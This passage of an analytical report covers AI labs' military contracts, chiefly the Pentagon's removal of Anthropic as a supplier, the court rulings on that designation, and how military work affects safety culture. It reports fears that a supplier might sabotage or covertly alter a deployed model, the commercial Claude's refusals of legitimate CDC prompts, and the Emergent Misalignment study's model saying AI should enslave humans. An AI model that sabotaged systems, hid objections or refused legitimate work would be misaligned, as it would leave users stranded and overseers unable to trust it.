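| Ceiling over two years, third-quarter pace | $100 million | $40 billion | 0.25% |
| Money committed by March 2026, November pace | $1 million | $50 billion | 0.002% |

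Prime contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman make more than 75 percent of their sales to defense customers. Measured by share of sales, they are at least 300 times as dependent on the military as OpenAI. If the Pentagon canceled the contract, OpenAI would lose less than one day's revenue each year.

The share is about the same as Google's would have been if Maven had grown to the $250 million a year Google's executives hoped for. Google gave up that revenue, and OpenAI could plainly afford to leave too, so the money from this contract poorly explains why it stays.

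The ratio excludes later contracts. The Pentagon published no dollar values for the May agreements, and OpenAI's models also reach the military through other companies' products. The 2025 contract may matter more as a way into further military work. "Once you get in, you want to expand," a former defense official told Hays. The official said that some companies try to avoid work connected with killing, but that such concerns can fade as the sums grow.

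Besides revenue, OpenAI gained access to Pentagon users and data. The Pentagon intends its AI portal, which now includes ChatGPT, for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The briefings and test data under the 2025 contract could help OpenAI build products that a competitor without them could not. Google and xAI have much the same arrangements, however, which limits OpenAI's advantage. One official also told Vincent that he worked far faster at home with a commercial model than on the Pentagon's portal, which did not let him build agents.

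OpenAI also has a political reason to keep the government friendly, even if its military orders are trivial. An arms maker obeys the Pentagon because it needs the orders, but the government can hurt an AI company in ways that have little to do with the size of its contracts, as it showed when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its IPO until 2027. Investors might react badly if the government turned against the company, and that could cost OpenAI far more than $100 million.

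Like General Electric's aerospace division, OpenAI for Government depends on government customers far more than the rest of its company does. OpenAI created the initiative when it won the 2025 contract. The Pentagon is only one of the federal, state and local agencies its staff serve, but losing it would hurt them much more than it would hurt the company as a whole. If OpenAI ever considered leaving military work, these staff would be best placed to advise it but would also have the most reason to object.

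### Evidence from Air Force research awards

How the military asks for what it wants may also affect whether its money makes a company dependent. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies this using a US Air Force program that gives research awards to small firms. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force named the technology it wanted, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

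Firms that win awards are usually better than firms that lose, so simply comparing the two would make the awards look more useful than they are. The study avoided this problem by using the ranking that decided who won. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded those above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so any sudden difference in how they did later is probably due to the award. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program before. The study followed them until early 2023.

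Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 7 percent. It also raised the chance of a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 points and led to more patents. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they made firms more likely to win another award from the same program, which open awards did not. The researchers regarded this as lock-in, because the Air Force kept paying the same firms without getting new technology from them.

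Open competitions also attracted younger firms with fewer military contracts, which could have explained the results. But open awards helped even firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Both findings make it more likely that the freedom to propose their own ideas itself helped firms. One researcher works for the Air Force, and another was an unpaid government employee during the study, though the cut-off design limits how much their sympathies could affect the result.

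Anduril won an open award in 2019 and then received at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. So the program can bring a firm into defense work as well as help it find private investors. A firm that raises venture capital has not necessarily moved away from military work.

The numbers do not apply to OpenAI. Howell and colleagues studied small firms, for which one award could be the first proof that a large customer was interested. OpenAI does not need a Pentagon award to persuade investors that its product works. The program also had no classified projects, while the most important part of OpenAI's military business runs on classified networks. Winning another small research award also involves a very different kind of dependence from becoming part of the software that military commands use every day.

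Open awards worked partly because firms could adapt something they were already building for private customers. The same may hold for the AI labs, whose 2025 contracts were broad enough to let them do this. A "mission model" built to the Pentagon's specification is closer to the silver paint. The first sign of lock-in at OpenAI would probably be its government staff spending more and more of their time on versions of the model that no civilian customer would buy.

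## Anthropic's limits on military use and its removal as a supplier

Anthropic sold a version of its Claude models built for national security customers, and by early 2026 the Pentagon relied on it for classified AI work. The Pentagon then removed Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not drop two limits on military use of Claude. Unlike the arms makers of the 1990s, Anthropic lost this work while American forces were still using its product.

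### How Claude reached classified networks

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would supply it to more of these agencies. Anthropic provided the model, Palantir the software analysts would use to access it, and Amazon the secure cloud. Anthropic therefore supplied the military mainly through another contractor, as did most of the machine shops in Kelley and Watkins's survey.

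In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial Claude runs with software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

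The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the company won one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts, and in August it agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The one problem on record arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this.

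### The two limits

Anthropic let military users do more with Claude than commercial customers could, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on mass surveillance by arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than a user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered Claude too unreliable for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. A better model might be reliable enough, but it would also make mass surveillance easier.

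The limits still allowed many uses of Claude in war. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in bombing Iran, including to identify targets. Neither limit prohibited this as long as people approved the strikes. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

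Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its limits, which existed only in the contract. Under its February 2026 arrangement, OpenAI had more control, at least on paper, because it planned to run its own screening software.

### From the demand to the designation

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. Starting on December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term in every contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise.

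The disagreement soon became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered contracts.

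Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks the same day.

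Michael completed a four-page risk assessment afterward, on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### The two sides' arguments

Trump and Hegseth argued that the president and his appointees decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a company's terms of service should not constrain them. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

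Michael had more practical concerns. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael feared that a company that disapproved of an operation might shut Claude off or change its behavior partway through. He thought that even if the company could not do that, it might hide changes in a later version, which testers might miss because nobody fully understands how such models work.

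The government also argued that its ordinary power to stop buying from Anthropic was not enough, because the company could still supply Claude as a subcontractor.

Amodei answered that the military makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit Claude's use in individual cases. Before the designation, he told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation one of its executives had asked about. He presented the two limits as a judgment about what Claude could do safely, although Anthropic also considered them essential to its founding purpose. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

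Anthropic also submitted evidence that it could not sabotage Claude in the way Michael described. Once the Pentagon or a contractor installs a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or turn it off. The model does not change by itself, and updating it requires replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it.

The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and it stopped relying on that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

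Unexpected refusals are a more plausible danger than sabotage. A model that has learned to avoid certain requests might refuse a legitimate one during an operation, much as the commercial Claude refused the CDC. But deleting two clauses from a contract would not remove this danger, because it would not retrain the model. The same worry applies to OpenAI, whose screening software could block a request on the Pentagon's networks.

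In June Trump addressed the risk of interference more directly, with a memo requiring vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Such a rule seems more proportionate than expelling one supplier, although it would not satisfy officials who think the supplier might secretly break it.

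### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under Section 3252, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. It challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

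Lin, the San Francisco judge, temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. She struck them down on August 27, six months after Trump's order, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Both men's posts attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

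Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. They also pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would be odd if it wanted to punish him for them. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations, because she thought the government might well have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company in public.

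This part of the case is more evenly balanced than Lin's language suggests. In his ultimatum, Hegseth made demands about the contract terms and did not ask Amodei to stop talking. But the lawyers also argued that Anthropic could have tampered with its models even if it had signed, which makes it harder to attribute the designation to the refusal alone.

Lin had other grounds. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she read this as aimed at covert acts, not open bargaining over a contract. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. He said a reorganization had given his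 office that responsibility. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

Lin sided with the government on some points. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. At oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black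 box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

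Henderson thought Congress had hostile states in mind when it wrote the law, and meant it for suppliers that might sabotage a product or steal data. She did not think it covered a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. The judges did not split strictly by the party of the president who appointed them. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson was appointed by a Republican, George H. W. Bush.

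The two rulings have different effects because they apply to different measures:

| Measure | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
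| Designation under the 2018 law | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on defense contracts | D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2-1 |

The Pentagon can comply with both rulings. It may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but it may not forbid those contractors from using Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may still buy it. The courts disagree on whether the government retaliated, and neither has authority over the other, since appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit in San Francisco. Axios expected the government to appeal (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

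On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree. That forecast rests on a short record of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

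### Taking Claude out

Many agencies acted within days of Trump's order. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Lin's injunction in March suspended the government-wide ban.

The Pentagon took longer because it used Claude more. On March 5 its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to defense contractors. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

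ChatGPT and Grok replaced Claude on Maven. Michael said soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. He had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to describe the change as an improvement. The official who told Vincent about working much faster at home was paying to use Claude there.

The measures also hurt contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some would have to reengineer products they sold to the government. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

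Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. In April the company announced that it would provide Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei discussed collaboration with White House officials. Around the same time, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described NASA and the National Security Agency starting to use the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and Hegseth had declared Anthropic a danger weeks earlier.

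### An exit forced by the customer

Anthropic already had civilian customers, so it hardly faced the usual problem of defense conversion. It also wanted to keep supplying the Pentagon, on terms the Pentagon had accepted until the fall of 2025, and did not choose to leave.

After 1990, the loss of military work mostly hurt arms makers' employees and their towns. When Anthropic was removed as a supplier, the Pentagon and its other contractors had to do much of the adjusting because they had built Claude into their systems. Their dependence gave Anthropic less bargaining power than it might have seemed to, because competing models were good enough to take over within months and the Pentagon could tolerate the disruption.

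The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the contract's maximum value. Lin blocked most of the measures before the estimate could be tested. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force.

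How much an AI lab depends on defense contracts is a poor measure of the government's power over it. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon's contracts, but not without all the companies that also worked for the Pentagon. Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic's relationships with those companies, and the government later conceded that no law authorized that threat.

Anthropic kept its capacity for military work after its removal as a supplier, as Google had after Maven. Within six weeks of the designation, Anthropic had a new model that government agencies wanted.

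### Whether other suppliers will set limits

Anthropic argued in its petition that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade associations also feared that the government could punish their members this way without making any findings first. In a separate brief, 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

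By May eight other companies had accepted agreements that allowed lawful operational use. The evidence is mixed on whether the designation influenced them. Hegseth had told Amodei before the break that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI had been looking for military customers for two years. The designation more likely made companies that had already accepted the Pentagon's terms more reluctant to ask for stricter ones later, because they now know what might happen if they do.

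Suppliers can still negotiate some conditions, as OpenAI did, but important parts of OpenAI's limits depend on existing law and policy. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the law allowed. The Pentagon seems willing to accept a supplier's limits when they mostly repeat obligations the Pentagon already has.

Many people would consider that the right outcome. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. If every supplier set its own rules, the military's options would depend on which company's software it was using, and another company's rules might be much worse than Anthropic's. Congress could prohibit mass surveillance and autonomous weapons for every supplier, and the prohibition would still apply if the military changed contractors.

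Anthropic did not dispute that the military should make military decisions. It claimed only a right to refuse to sell its product for certain purposes. The Pentagon could have bought another model, as Lin stressed, and eventually it did. The argument from democracy supports switching suppliers well, but it gives much less support to cutting a company off from unrelated customers for refusing to sell, particularly while Congress has not settled the questions in dispute.

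The designation could also encourage what Michael feared most, a supplier that hides its objections inside a model nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic stated its objections in the contract, where the Pentagon could read them before deciding whether to buy. If suppliers learn that they will be punished for objecting openly, those with doubts about military uses will have a reason to keep quiet.

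## What military work does to safety culture

Military work could harm safety culture by keeping hazards secret, adding pressure to deliver, and driving away the employees most likely to object. It could also make suppliers wary of objecting openly, as Anthropic's removal may have done. But the harm is not inevitable, since the US Navy's submarines have one of the best safety records of any dangerous technology.

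### Two theories of accidents

Researchers disagree about whether good management can prevent disasters with dangerous technology. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. They called these high-reliability organizations because they had far fewer serious accidents than the difficulty of their work would suggest. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a danger on the flight deck could halt operations.

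The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies will eventually fail however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Safeguards can make matters worse, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, found support for Perrow in the history of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms also went off at other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, which sent the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters to their planes. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

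The two theories lead to different expectations about military discipline. La Porte and Rochlin thought that intensive training and a shared commitment to safety helped keep aircraft carriers safe. Sagan thought that strong loyalty could also lead people to hide mistakes from outsiders. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a space shuttle and its seven astronauts, drew on both theories. The board wanted NASA to believe that it could prevent serious accidents, but also to remember that more layers of protection are not always better.

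AI models resemble Perrow's complex systems in that nobody fully understands how they work. The speed at which a failure would spread depends more on what the model is used for. An analyst can check a model's summary of a report before acting on it, but has much less time to check each target when software proposes hundreds in a day.

### The Navy's submarines

In April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test, killing all 129 people aboard. Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program to keep submarines watertight and able to surface if flooding starts. The Navy limited each submarine's depth and maneuvers until the submarine passed an independent recertification.

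According to a Navy statement published by SpaceRef, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more over the next 40 years, but it lost only one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, and the Navy thinks the program would not have prevented the loss.

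These totals depend on what counts as a loss, as the Navy's chief historian warned in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018). Some submarines sank in shipyards, for example, and the Navy raised others and returned them to service. Early submarines were also much cruder, so accidents would probably have become rarer even without SUBSAFE. Still, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine when it made its statement, which is hard to explain by how losses are counted.

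The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied SUBSAFE to learn why the Navy had done better than NASA. The Navy's safety requirements were clear, and it rarely waived them. A program manager, who had to worry about cost and schedule, could relax a requirement only if the officials responsible for the technical rules and a separate organization that checked compliance both agreed. SUBSAFE was also relatively immune to budget pressure, and its training covered the Thresher and Scorpion disasters in detail.

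The board found similar habits at Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and when nobody offered one, managers had to look for problems themselves. Its director served for at least eight years. By 2003 the nuclear Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident.

NASA is a civilian agency with similar official goals, but many of its safety offices were funded by the programs they were supposed to oversee. Over 22 years, shuttle managers came to treat strikes by loose foam as a maintenance problem because shuttles had survived earlier strikes, until one destroyed Columbia. The comparison suggests that whether an organization is military matters less than whether someone other than the program manager is in charge of the safety rules.

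The Navy also adopted these rules only after a disaster. It was just as disciplined and secretive before the rules, when it lost sixteen submarines, as it was afterward, when it lost almost none.

### Secrecy

Secrecy can harm safety by limiting who can notice a hazard. South Africa's Project Coast, which answered only to a small committee, was an extreme case. The American weapons laboratories were secret too, but an independent federal board with access to them could criticize how they handled nuclear hazards. The Rudman panel and the Los Alamos investigators blamed the laboratories' lapses mostly on culture and management.

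SUBSAFE shows that a program can be safe while the public knows little about it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy began releasing its records on the Thresher in September 2020, after a lawsuit. The released records now run to more than 4,000 pages. By 2020, the Navy had been using the lessons of the accident for more than half a century, while outsiders could not read most of the evidence. That worked because people inside the Navy had both the information and the authority to act on it.

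In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute point out that companies conceal how they build their models, while classification conceals how the military uses them. Perhaps nobody has full information about both. In *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor the systems it buys. Its inventories of AI projects are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 of them by 2023.

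The Pentagon also disclosed little about how it had vetted the four labs that won prototype contracts in 2025. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an official said the department was using "risk management practices" but declined to explain further. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, thought the Pentagon had missed an easy chance to say it would test the models with the companies. When he ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he had talked publicly about testing without revealing anything sensitive.

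Government testing of the most capable models also became less open in 2026. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also working with companies on secret safety measures, an approach lawmakers criticized as ad hoc (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

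The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it made sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Commerce Department has an independent center for AI safety, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of this secrecy may be justified, since describing a dangerous flaw can help an attacker. But the Navy's compliance checkers were independent of the programs they checked, and reporting to the White House makes the center less independent of an administration that wants the military to adopt AI quickly.

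In the fall of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Such evaluators can study the ordinary models that military versions start from, but they will find it much harder to see what happens on a classified network. Anthropic's own employees could not see what soldiers asked Claude Gov, so evaluators with similar access could not have seen it either. OpenAI planned to run its own screening software for the Pentagon, which could let its cleared staff see more. An outside evaluator would also need a clearance, and probably the Pentagon's consent.

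### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Military customers also impose strict rules. The vetting Anthropic went through for its security clearance, for example, can make model weights harder to steal. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the main rules on autonomy in weapons.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't ban either kind or require anyone to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon.

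Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for instructions. Operators need controls they can easily understand, with a clear way to switch functions off. When engineers change the software, testers have to check that critical safety features still work.

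Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before the military can field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Some defensive systems don't need these reviews, such as operator-supervised systems that protect a ship or base from sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews, but not the testing rules, in cases of urgent military need.

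Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Officials may have avoided the reviews, or the military may not have developed a weapon that needed one. Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security noticed a weaker standard in the 2023 version. The old directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while the new one requires "sufficient confidence."

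There is still no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Congress could set rules by law, and a Senate panel approved some in summer 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive does little to improve safety at the AI labs, because most of what they sell falls outside it. It exempts cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. A chatbot that summarizes intelligence or suggests targets to an analyst is probably not a weapon under these rules, even if the military later bombs the targets it suggested.

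Toh and Ayoub describe a project in which a team led by the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. If those drones carried weapons, the Pentagon would have to test the whole system, including the model. So a lab's model would undergo the strictest military testing mainly when it became part of a weapon, which is the kind of work labs have been most reluctant to discuss.

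### Pressure from the customer

The Pentagon has been pushing for speed. Hegseth called the purchase of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow," and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had halved its operational testing office, and she thought it had awarded the 2025 contracts too quickly for proper risk assessments.

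Civilian customers can be as impatient as military ones, as Boston was when it ordered Boeing's trolleys. The International Space Station's schedule also put pressure on NASA's shuttle managers.

A military buyer can also pay an organization that is not subject to cost or schedule pressure to check safety. The Air Force relies on the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization, to check its rockets independently before launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that expendable rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time with these checks, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The board credited the checks, though the Air Force may also have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

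AI labs also face pressure to make models that refuse less. A disputed OpenAI document, for example, mentioned "minimal refusal rates." To reduce refusals, a company can rewrite its usage policy without changing the software. It can remove the separate programs that block prompts or answers; Claude Gov lacked these programs. It can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, or train the model further on military requests paired with helpful answers.

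Further training changes the model's weights, so it could affect how the model responds to requests unrelated to the ones the company had in mind. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

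That difference suggests that a model trained to help soldiers might still behave well on other tasks if the training made clear that they had a legitimate reason to ask. But writing bad code is very different from answering military requests, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a military model. A company would need to test the military version on ordinary questions too, and keep it separate from the version it sells to the public.

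Even a change to a model's system prompt can have unintended effects. In July 2025, shortly before xAI won its Pentagon contract, its model Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Khlaaf attributed this to a new system prompt meant to nudge the model toward a particular view.

Fewer refusals can also make a system safer, since an unexpected refusal could disrupt an operation. Khlaaf and West count availability among the properties a safety-critical system needs. But treating a low refusal rate as a goal in itself is dangerous, because a developer that counts only refusals will see an improvement whether the model stops refusing requests by mistake or stops refusing those it should refuse.

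### Who leaves and who joins

Military contracts may also change who works at a lab. The employees most troubled by military use may be the most likely to speak up about other hazards. If they leave and people more comfortable with the work replace them, the lab would lose internal critics even if its rules stayed the same.

Some people have resigned from Google and OpenAI over military work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans and autonomous killing deserved more deliberation than OpenAI had given them.

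A handful of resignations shows that some employees cared enough to give up their jobs, but not that the labs became less safe. Judging that would require knowing how many comparable people stayed, who replaced those who left, and whether employees reported fewer problems afterward. Kalinowski worked on robots and Liguori on power grids, so neither departure obviously removed someone who checked the military's models. Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, so his departure is better evidence that resignations make labs less safe, though he had already failed to change the company's decision while he was there.

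NASA provides better evidence that staff changes can damage safety. When it moved shuttle operations to a single contractor in the 1990s, experienced engineers changed jobs and less experienced ones took over management roles. NASA came to depend on the contractor to find problems, and it cut the number of mandatory inspection points by more than half. But NASA made these changes to save money, and the engineers did not change jobs in protest against their work.

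Military work can attract careful people. Veterans who join AI labs may bring testing habits that many software engineers never learned. Shanahan, a retired general, was among those pressing the Pentagon to say more about its tests. By 2003, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 people about the Challenger disaster, even though the accident was NASA's.

### Whether general-purpose models meet military standards

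Khlaaf and West worry more about AI companies' influence on the military than the reverse. They think the companies have replaced demanding safety methods, some of which originated in the nuclear industry, with weaker ones that have the same names.

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept. Engineers then identify what could go wrong with a particular system in a particular setting and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave elected institutions to decide which ones were acceptable.

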